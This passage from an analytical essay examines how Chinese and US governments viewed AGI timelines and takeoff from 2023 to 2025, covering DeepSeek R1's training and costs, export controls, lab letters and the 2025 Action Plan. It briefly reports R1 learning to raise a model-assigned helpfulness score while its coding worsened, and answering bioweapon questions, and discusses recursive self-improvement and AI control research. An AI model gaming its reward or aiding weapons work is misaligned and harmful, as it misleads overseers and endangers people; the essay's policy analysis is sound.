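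### The industry ministry's competition

The clearest evidence of how the bureaucracy understood the Politburo's phrase is from August 2023, when China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023). The notice invited companies and institutes to compete on tasks in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and 通用人工智能. The ministry would choose up to five entrants for each task, give them up to two years and then name up to three winners. It mentioned no central budget, but expected the local authorities and state companies that nominated entrants to help them with money and other resources.

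The tasks under 通用人工智能 covered what a modern chatbot industry needs, and none required a machine that could match people at most work. Entrants could build chips, data sets, risk-control software, or large models for language, speech, images or several of these at once. The language models were to reach an "advanced world level" in Chinese and English by 2025, and to be used in car dashboards, robots or voice assistants.

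Entrants who chose to build a computing cluster had to connect at least 1,024 AI chips by 2025. Commentators often quote this minimum as if it were the size the ministry wanted. But the ministry's other requirements suggest that it did not expect much larger clusters. It wanted training chips that could do at least 500 trillion calculations a second, and clusters that could do more than 500,000 trillion. A cluster of 1,024 chips running at the minimum speed would do 512,000 trillion, just above the requirement.

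### Beijing and other local governments

Beijing's city government took general AI more seriously than the national ministries did. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, it issued measures and a partnership plan, both with 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") in the title. In Heide's account, city officials had listened to the people building large models, and they called the need for computing power "urgent". Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre were to pool chips and subsidize their use, and the city planned to draw on more computing power from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. The partnership's nine founding members would share training data.

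Officials in Beijing also wanted research on the theory of reasoning, on AI agents that act by themselves, and on ways to reach general AI other than large language models. They showed interest in "intent alignment", or making a system do what its users mean, which was then a central topic at Western labs. Few governments were writing about it in mid-2023. Beijing's officials had probably picked up the term from the many leading Chinese AI companies and institutes based in the city.

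Anhui and Guangdong announced their own programmes, and the Jamestown Foundation traces local pilot projects under the AGI label back to 2020. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the details of the newer programmes still favoured health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Both descriptions seem accurate, since local officials were paying for research into general systems but justified it by what the systems would do for local industry and services.

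### What the founders said

In May 2023 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that his new lab would work on AGI and would start with language models, because they were probably a necessary step. In a second 36Kr interview, in July 2024, he said "Our destination is AGI". He thought it might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. Counted from that interview, his range is 2026 to 2034. Altman's "few thousand days", from two months later, covers much the same years but refers to superintelligence rather than AGI.

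Liang also said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the American ban on advanced chips. This helps explain why a Chinese lab might believe in AGI and still train on a modest scale. He could say this because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. ChinaTalk reports his complaint that Chinese investors want quick returns and hesitate to back real innovation. Because he had no outside investors to impress, his talk of AGI is harder to dismiss as fundraising than his rivals' talk is.

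Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". This was a claim about what was worth working on rather than a forecast, and someone who expected AGI to take three decades could agree with it. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI with the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s, which few who set out completed. The comparison suggests a long and costly effort more than a sudden acceleration.

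Tang Jie of Zhipu went furthest, saying the company was doing research "around superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping AI under control once it is much more capable than people. Tang evidently considered superintelligence possible and worth preparing for, though he gave no date for it in the remarks ChinaTalk quoted. He may also have been following OpenAI's research agenda, as many labs did.

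### The doubters

Others in the Chinese industry thought this was premature. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said that the most powerful AI of the day was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Li had as much access to the technology as any of the founders, since Baidu had its own large model and was one of the first Chinese companies to show a rival to ChatGPT. But Baidu also had products to sell to people who wanted AI to be useful immediately.

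The venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional" and saw "no point" in dealing with China's generative AI start-ups. Venture capitalists make their money by backing unlikely successes, so his refusal suggests he expected little from the field. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Zhu said the company was "almost" making him believe in AGI. By early 2025, 01.AI, the start-up of the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had backed away from training foundation models, the large general models that other products build on.

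### AGI without takeoff

The founders and the national government had very different goals. Liang, Yang and Tang wanted to build AGI, while ministries used the Chinese term for AGI to mean large models that would improve factories and public services. This difference was limited to the national government and a few start-ups, though. Robin Li's view was closer to that of the *People's Daily* than to Liang's, and Beijing city officials were closer to the start-ups than to the industry ministry.

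The gap between them on timelines is harder to judge, because Liang's range for AGI included both 2026 and 2034 and the government named no date. An official who privately expected AGI by about 2035 would have barely disagreed with him, but would have had no reason to hurry in 2023.

The labs and the government hardly disagreed about takeoff in public, because neither said much about it. Of these founders, Liang came closest to discussing it, in the 2024 interview. He considered mathematics and programming natural testing grounds for AGI because, as in the board game Go, a machine can check its own answers, and might reach a high level of intelligence by teaching itself. That is a reason to expect fast progress in some fields, but it is not a claim that AI will recursively improve itself.

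The Chinese founders' silence on recursive self-improvement is weaker evidence that they didn't expect a takeoff than it seems, since even Amodei mentioned it only in a footnote. But Amodei and Altman both discussed what would come after human-level AI, while the Chinese founders, with the partial exception of Tang, spoke of AGI as the endpoint. Their statements before 2025 suggest that most of them expected AGI, but give little sign that they expected a takeoff to follow.

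## The DeepSeek R1 release and its effect in Washington and Beijing

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, came close to it in competitive programming, and was free for anyone to download. R1 showed that a Chinese lab had nearly caught up with American ones at a low price. Its simple training method had also made a model much better at reasoning, which was evidence about how fast AI might improve. Officials in both countries reacted mostly to the narrower gap between Chinese and American labs.

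### How DeepSeek trained R1

Labs had often taught models to reason by having them imitate solutions that people wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an alternative based on reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek's researchers started from V3, a general model the company had released in December 2024. They gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as calculations with one right result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and software rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself.

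Training made an attempt more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. The size of the adjustment was the attempt's distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 12 of a group's 16 attempts are right, the adjustment for each right one is about 0.6. If only one is right, its adjustment is about 3.9. So a rare success on a hard problem changes the model far more than a routine success on an easy one, and a problem the model always solves doesn't change it at all.

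The researchers tested an experimental version, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it learned to recheck its work. The answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. For R1, the researchers therefore added example conversations and further rounds of training, some of which used other models to score helpfulness and safety. R1 reached 79.8% on the AIME, compared with the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for o1.

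DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of the training method, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025).

R1 gave some reason to expect faster progress. AI research involves a lot of mathematics and programming, and a model that learns from checkable problems doesn't need people to write out solutions. The method was also so new that spending $1 million on this stage of training instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

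There were also reasons for caution. Many research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, have no answer that software can check. When DeepSeek's researchers used a model to score helpfulness, R1 could learn to raise its score while its programming got worse. On a test of real software repairs, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems, compared with 42.0% for V3 and 50.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

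OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. An official who followed the field closely would have had most of the evidence about takeoff by then. Four months later, R1 showed that the training method was simple and that a Chinese lab could reproduce the result.

### What the published costs cover

The widely quoted cost in January 2025, about $5.6 million, was for V3. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company's figure for R1 covers only the additional training done on top of V3. DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chip by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

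| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek's training cost totals for V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million. The company left out its earlier research and the test runs that led to V3's design. The R1 total also omits experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips. Both totals are chip hours multiplied by an hourly price, so they leave out salaries, data and the cost of serving users.

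Journalists and experts often misreported DeepSeek's training costs. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, gave V3's cost as R1's. Gregory Allen of CSIS, in written testimony to a House committee, mistakenly said that V3's total left out fine-tuning. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, was right on the larger point that nobody should compare the cost of one successful run with an American company's whole budget. He cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. This estimate, which rests on anonymous sources, is about 290 times the V3 figure.

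Amodei argued that even V3's $5.6 million training cost was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of AI was falling about fourfold each year, so American models from a year earlier should have cost about four times as much as an equally good one in January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, by enough to roughly halve its expected cost, so it would normally have cost about an eighth as much as they did. By that reasoning, V3 beat the trend only if the American models had cost more than about $45 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

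He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but figures in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) support his guess. Better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, and chip performance per dollar had been doubling every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by about three-quarters each year. R1 should therefore have done little to change anyone's estimate of how fast costs were falling, though it was surprising that a Chinese company demonstrated the latest drop first.

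### Nvidia and the president

Investors took a week to react to R1. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss ever by any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store.

Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer that investors had concluded "you can be a fast follower and capture a lot of the gains". If so, spending ten times as much to be first might not be worth it. By contrast, investors who thought R1 had brought superintelligence closer would have had a reason to buy Nvidia shares, since superintelligence would run on Nvidia's chips. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling", and the company had recovered most of the loss by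 March.

Trump spoke to Republican members of Congress that same Monday. DW reported that he hoped R1 would be a "wake-up call" for American industries, which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also called DeepSeek's innovations "good because you don't have to spend as much money". David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". Sacks also claimed that it proved Trump right to have rescinded Biden's AI safety rules, because China did not impose similar restrictions. (China had recently adopted extensive ones, as Meyer pointed out.)

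Trump's comment about money shows the belief gap most clearly. If AI is a product of roughly fixed quality, a cheaper way to make it saves money. Amodei considers this a natural mistake because, in his experience, labs put every saving into training a smarter model, so cheaper training brings powerful AI sooner and total spending still rises. Trump was speaking off the cuff, and a few days earlier he had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, so the remark is weak evidence of what he believed. But on the same day he threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, which Trager said would make those data centres much more expensive. If Trump had expected superintelligence during his term, he would have had good reason not to tax the chips needed to build it.

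### Opposite lessons about export controls

R1 also reopened the argument about American controls on chip exports. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress, because engineers who couldn't buy unlimited chips had learned to do more with each one. Once China made its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the efficient methods.

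DeepSeek's engineering gives this argument some support. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls, partly by slowing the connections between chips. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for working around slow connections. So the controls probably influenced what DeepSeek invented.

It is much harder to show that the export controls sped up China's AI progress overall. RAND argued that American labs look for efficiencies too, and that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. Researchers with more chips can also run more experiments. Liang had said that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's main problem.

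R1 was a poor test of the export controls. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls took effect, and the H800 remained legal until October 2023. According to Allen, officials had expected Nvidia to need years to develop a new chip for China, but the company slowed the connections of chips it had already made by blowing fuses in them. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until the following October. In the 12 months before it closed, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion worth of products to China.

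RAND and Amodei both concluded that Washington should tighten its chip export rules and ban the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China. The H20 has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, but its fast memory makes it well suited to running reasoning models, which do much of their computation after training.

Amodei's argument was the only one of the three that depended on a takeoff. He now thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would take millions of chips to make. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of it to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while. Because AI can help to make smarter AI, that temporary lead might become a "durable advantage". Amodei had left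 self-improvement to a footnote three months earlier, but now it was one of his reasons for keeping the chips from China.

RAND reached much the same conclusion based on the ordinary value of having more chips, and Brookings opposed broad controls without discussing AGI. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said he was "thrilled to empower" the bureau that enforces the controls, which is consistent with either line of reasoning. Trump's and Sacks's remarks were about competition, cost and regulation, and neither man used R1 to forecast AGI.

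### Liang meets the leadership

On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang about the government's annual work report. Li's office must have invited him because of DeepSeek's earlier work. On 17 February, Liang also attended Xi Jinping's symposium with business leaders. R1 was famous by then, but according to ChinaTalk, the most prestigious seats went to makers of hardware and cars such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The voice ChinaTalk labels "Skeptic" took the event as a signal that the government's crackdown on technology companies was over.

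In his March work report, Li promised "the extensive application of large AI models", along with AI-enabled phones and computers. He also restated the AI Plus initiative from the year before. Nothing in the report suggests that Liang had tried to persuade the premier to pursue AGI.

The official summary of the Politburo's April study session did not mention AGI, although the Politburo had called for general AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If R1 had convinced the leadership that human-level AI was close, the session would have been a natural occasion to return to the subject. The leaders may have preferred not to alarm Washington, but that would not explain why they used the term in 2023.

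### DeepSeek in hospitals and air conditioners

Chinese officials came to think more highly of their own country's AI after R1. The Carnegie Endowment describes a "newly found confidence" among leaders who seemed surprised by DeepSeek's success. China now appeared to have largely closed the gap with the United States that ChatGPT had revealed.

In their confidence, they focused mainly on spreading the technology. Doctors consulted DeepSeek's models when planning treatment, hotel groups used them for customer service and officials used them in searches for missing people. Companies added DeepSeek to products from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners. Local governments and state-owned companies were the leading adopters despite heavy debts, partly because officials wanted to attract investment and show the central leadership that they were competent. Open weights made this affordable,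 since a province could build on DeepSeek's model without paying to train its own.

Private investors were less impressed, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Bank of China and Alibaba announced large investment plans, but ChinaTalk found no sign of a national effort to concentrate resources on AGI. Xi spoke in general terms about mobilizing the country as it had once mobilized to build nuclear weapons and a satellite, but he did not order a similar effort for AI.

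The adoption rush is what one would expect from a government that had just learned it could get very good AI cheaply. Like other enthusiasm for adoption, it is slightly better evidence of the government's view of takeoff than of its timelines, but it is weak evidence even of that, because installing free software costs little and a hospital can replace one model with the next.

### Passports and open weights

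The authorities also began to treat DeepSeek's staff as a national asset. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its employees. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. The authorities also told China's leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, where they might share sensitive information.

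These limits are the best evidence that R1 changed official thinking about more than rank and price. A government that expected AI to start improving itself soon would have a strong reason to guard the few people who know how to build it. But governments also guard the engineers who build jet engines and chips, without expecting those technologies to improve themselves. Carnegie offers a simpler explanation, that the Party tends to tighten its control over technology companies when it feels technologically strong.

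The authorities also let DeepSeek keep publishing its most valuable work. Anyone in Washington could download R1's weights, and the company's researchers described their training method in detail in *Nature* months after the reports about passports. A government that expected the next few models to decide the balance of power would probably have stopped this before worrying about foreign travel. The policy makes more sense if officials wanted to keep a successful team at home and have the world use Chinese models.

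### Gao Wen's "strong AI" and Xi's warning

Some people close to the Chinese leadership spoke more ambitiously about AI after R1. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" usually means something close to AGI. He also called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. ChinaTalk's Believer treats this as the language of a race to AGI. The article shows that the Party's newspaper was willing to print the idea, but the passages ChinaTalk quotes give no date for strong AI, and Gao runs a state-backed laboratory that benefits when leaders take AI seriously.

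At the April study session, Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Carnegie links this to growing official interest in the dangers of frontier AI, and notes that China had begun to pursue technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems. Someone who expected a takeoff would want all of these measures, but so would someone worried about fraud, cyberattacks or unemployment, and Xi's warning could refer to either kind of risk.

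### How long a follower stays behind

R1 did bear on whether the leader stays ahead, a part of the labs' argument that both governments cared about. Allen judged DeepSeek's January models to be about as good as the best American ones of the previous summer. Amodei put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. He told ChinaTalk that the "new fact" was a new competitor, and that people had been "way overreacting".

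How much a half-year lag matters depends on takeoff. A country that far behind can still sell good products and equip its armed forces if AI improves steadily, but the lag could become a very large gap in capability if AI starts to speed up its own development. Trump's call to compete and Beijing's new confidence both make sense without any such acceleration.

Amodei also thought catching up would not stay cheap. In his view, reasoning models had reached a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good ones because nobody had yet spent much on this kind of training. He expected that once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on it, a follower would need far more chips to keep up. If he was right, officials who concluded from R1 that catching up is cheap were generalizing from an unusual few months.

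## US policy in 2025 and the rejection of takeoff forecasts

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. Over the rest of the year, his administration built a new policy around winning a race with China, while Anthropic told it to expect AI that matched Nobel Prize winners before the end of Trump's term. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued publicly that predictions of a fast takeoff had been wrong. Officials mostly left takeoff out of their formal documents, which kept more of Biden's precautions than the administration's change of tone suggested.

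### A new order and a speech in Paris

On 23 January, Trump signed a replacement order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The review included Biden's national security memorandum, which the revoked order had called for. Trump's order contains no forecast of what AI will be able to do.

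Vice President JD Vance described the administration's view of AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised light regulation, AI free of ideological bias and American technology that would remain the world's standard. Later in the speech, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). But he added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

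Most of this is compatible with any view of takeoff, but Vance's claim about work is harder to reconcile with the labs' forecasts. He said AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers "really miss the point". AGI could by definition do most office work, so anyone who expects AGI has to take replacement seriously. Vance may have meant this as a promise rather than a prediction, because he said it while pledging a "pro-worker growth path" for AI.

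### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the White House

In February the White House science office asked the public for advice on the action plan. Just Security lists Google, several think tanks and a news publishers' association among those who responded by the 15 March deadline.

In a letter of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) used Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", including the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and predicted that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company expressed this forecast with three different degrees of confidence, so an official who read all three could reasonably have asked which one it believed. The date in the letter is only the earliest possibility, but Anthropic also wrote there, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. In a summary for the public, the company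 wrote that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this to Amodei's essay, which was much less definite.

The letter's recommendations depended on the date to different degrees:

- **Power.** Anthropic expected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by the same year. This target makes little sense without a short timeline, or at least very fast growth in computing.
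- **Chips.** It wanted controls on Nvidia's H20 and a lower limit on exports that needed no review. Buyers in many countries could then order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence.
- **Security.** It proposed classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, and asked for foreign AI development to become a top intelligence priority.
- **Testing.** It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute. Its own tests had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was plainly malicious. It thought testing should become compulsory if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security.
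- **The economy.** It wanted better surveys of how people use AI at work, and a study of how AI might change what the government can tax.

Anthropic did not mention recursive self-improvement in the letter, although Amodei had cited it in January as a reason to keep chips from China. Officials who relied on the letter would have seen a short timeline but not the main argument for a fast takeoff.

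A week later, OpenAI (2025) described the American industry as approaching AGI but gave no date. It offered three principles about progress: a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year, and the time it takes to improve a model keeps shrinking.

The first two principles do not imply a takeoff. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain might require ten times the resources of the last. If the total cost of a given capability also fell tenfold each year, a fixed budget would buy one such gain a year, so progress would be steady. Only the third principle is a claim about acceleration. OpenAI supported it by observing that computers once took 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark and now took one or two. This evidence is suggestive, but the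 time taken also depends on how hard the designers make each benchmark.

In its letter, OpenAI put more weight on China than on AGI's arrival. It warned that R1 showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and protection from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. In return, it proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testers. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman had called for AI regulation many times, so the letter gave more evidence to those who suspect labs of talking up AI to win favourable rules. OpenAI's public summary referred to people's freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances", where the letter used "AGI". This suggests OpenAI was a little bolder with officials than with the public, unlike Anthropic, which was bolder with the public.

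### The AI Safety Institute loses its name

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

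Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop judged that CAISI's primary role was more or less the same, since it remained the industry's main contact in government and would still test models under voluntary agreements. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as marking a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

CAISI's instructions support both readings. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which were also the main concerns of Biden's testers. But while a tester can demonstrate that an existing model helps with a cyberattack, the danger from a takeoff comes mostly from models that nobody has built yet. A body limited to demonstrable risks would struggle to study a takeoff before it began. Lutnick left out the memorandum's test for AI that builds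 other dangerous AI, though "such as" would have allowed CAISI to run it anyway.

### The Action Plan and the 2024 memorandum

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the names of Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, then serving as national security adviser. They described a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win that race by selling the most AI, without building AGI first. The terms AGI and superintelligence appear in neither the plan nor Biden's memorandum.

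America's AI Action Plan predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but not how quickly these would come. It repeated Vance's reassurance that AI would complement Americans' work instead of replacing it. It also described "limited and slow adoption" by large organizations as a bigger obstacle than a lack of good models. Sullivan had made much the same point in 2024.

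The table compares the plan's main measures, from the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with those of the memorandum.

| Measure | Memorandum, October 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for national security risks | Voluntary; at least two frontier models within 180 days | In partnership with developers; no number or deadline | Kept, but looser |
| Tests for AI that builds dangerous AI | On the list for the first tests | Absent | Dropped |
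| Protecting labs from theft | Threat warnings for companies | Help against hackers and insiders | Kept |
| Research on safe AI | A priority for agencies | Programmes on interpretability, control and robustness | Kept, more specific |
| Power and data centres | Faster permits, with clean power | Faster permits, exemptions from environmental review, federal land | Extended, without the climate goal |
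| Chip exports | Support for existing controls | Location checks on chips, new controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Extended |
| Foreign AI researchers | Easier entry to the country | Absent | Dropped |
| Use by agencies | Simpler buying, shared computing | Language models for all staff whose work could benefit | Extended |
| Openly released models | No comparable programme | Federal support | Added |
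| State AI laws | Outside its scope | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules | Added |
| Political bias | Outside its scope | Government contracts only for "objective" models | Added |

Trump signed three executive orders the same day, according to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page. They promoted exports of American AI, sped up permits for data centres and barred what Trump called "woke AI" from the federal government.

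Trump's position on immigration is enough to explain why the plan has nothing on foreign researchers, whatever his advisers thought of AI. The disappearance of the test is stronger evidence because the test is linked to takeoff. But the plan does not list individual tests in the same detail, so it may leave such choices to CAISI.

Other parts of the plan would be most valuable if AI became far more capable. The plan conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. It proposed research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and AI control (keeping a system within limits even if it behaves badly). The reason it gave was that an army can't rely on a system whose behaviour it can't predict. It also called for government data centres able to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states, partly because of the "vastly expanded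 capabilities AI systems could have in the future".

The plan's proposals on jobs are also more cautious than its introduction. Officials were to study "a range of potential AI impact levels" and help pay to retrain people who lost work to AI. These are precautions against an outcome that the plan's authors had told the public not to expect.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. Trump's officials called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects themselves, a change Anthropic had asked for. A government that expected the first mover to win would badly want to know how close its rivals were, but so would a government worried about ordinary military uses of AI.

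Both labs could claim some success. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March letter, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers. OpenAI got voluntary testing and some pressure on the states, but no federal override of state laws, which it had acknowledged would need an act of Congress. In a second letter in October, OpenAI (2025) praised the plan for recognizing AI's importance to the national interest.

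The White House had accepted much of the labs' advice without adopting their forecast. This was easy because little of the advice depended on the forecast's date. The main exception was the 50-gigawatt target for 2027, and the plan sets no such target for that or any other year. Like US policy in 2024, the plan is consistent with insurance against a takeoff, although the White House was less open than Sullivan about what it was insuring against.

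### Sacks's case against takeoff

On 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave all its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He thought the evidence suggested the opposite.

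His first premise was that the best models scored about the same on benchmarks. His second was that companies kept overtaking each other with each release, which he thought "shouldn’t be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". These premises are strong evidence that no company was far into a takeoff of its own in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2027. Even Anthropic's earliest date for powerful AI was then more than a year away.

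Forethought's toy model of a takeoff shows why an early tie can be a poor guide to how close rivals will stay. In the version where progress accelerates, software efficiency first doubles after two months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Suppose a rival starts two months after the leader and stays two months behind. After four months, the leader has completed two doublings and the rival one, so the leader's software is twice as efficient. After a little over seven months, the leader has completed eight doublings and the rival three, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient.

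Close competition could also continue during a fast takeoff, if companies copied each other's methods quickly or made the same discoveries at about the same time. Sacks treated a fast takeoff and a lasting advantage for the leader as one prediction, but evidence that no company is pulling far ahead counts mainly against the lasting advantage.

Sacks's third premise was that models were specializing in personality, coding or mathematics, instead of one model "becoming all-knowing". Specialization is evidence against a single system that is best at everything, but it has little bearing on recursive self-improvement, which requires AI to be good at AI research. Coding and mathematics are a large part of that research.

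The premise most relevant to takeoff speed is that models still need people. Sacks wrote that they were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning they did not choose their own goals. People had to supply context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat the process. If every step of AI research works this way, it can't go much faster than the people checking it.

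This is Sacks's best argument, but it describes the models of 2025, and part of it is irrelevant because AI does not need its own goals to speed up research that people assign to it. Software can also check many programs and mathematical answers, as DeepSeek had shown when it trained R1. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled with people still involved, though a doubling is far short of the explosion that Sacks was rejecting.

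The rest of the post was about power, profits and jobs, and its points don't settle how quickly AI will improve. Sacks counted five large American companies competing at the frontier. He expected open models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and start-ups to build specialized products on top of general models. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and thought competition would make this harder. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

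Sacks qualified his argument more than his post's opening line suggests. He called progress "strong", accepted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and did not guarantee that the market would stay decentralized. Given these caveats, the post makes a claim about the current situation, although it sounds like a prediction.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against both the most destructive and the most utopian scenarios. Two news outlets were more sceptical. One of them, Axios, objected in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* that today's leaders can lose to a company nobody has founded yet, as early search engines lost to Google. That is a good reason to doubt that the five companies will stay on top, but it is not evidence against Sacks's view of takeoff.

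Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, questioned the claim about jobs, citing a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". Lichtenberg also cited Federal Reserve economists who expected AI to raise productivity but warned that the boost might fade, as it did with the light bulb. Those economists doubted AI's importance more than Sacks did. Neither article challenged the weakest step in the argument, the inference that close competition today means there will be no fast takeoff later.

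### Selling the H200 to China

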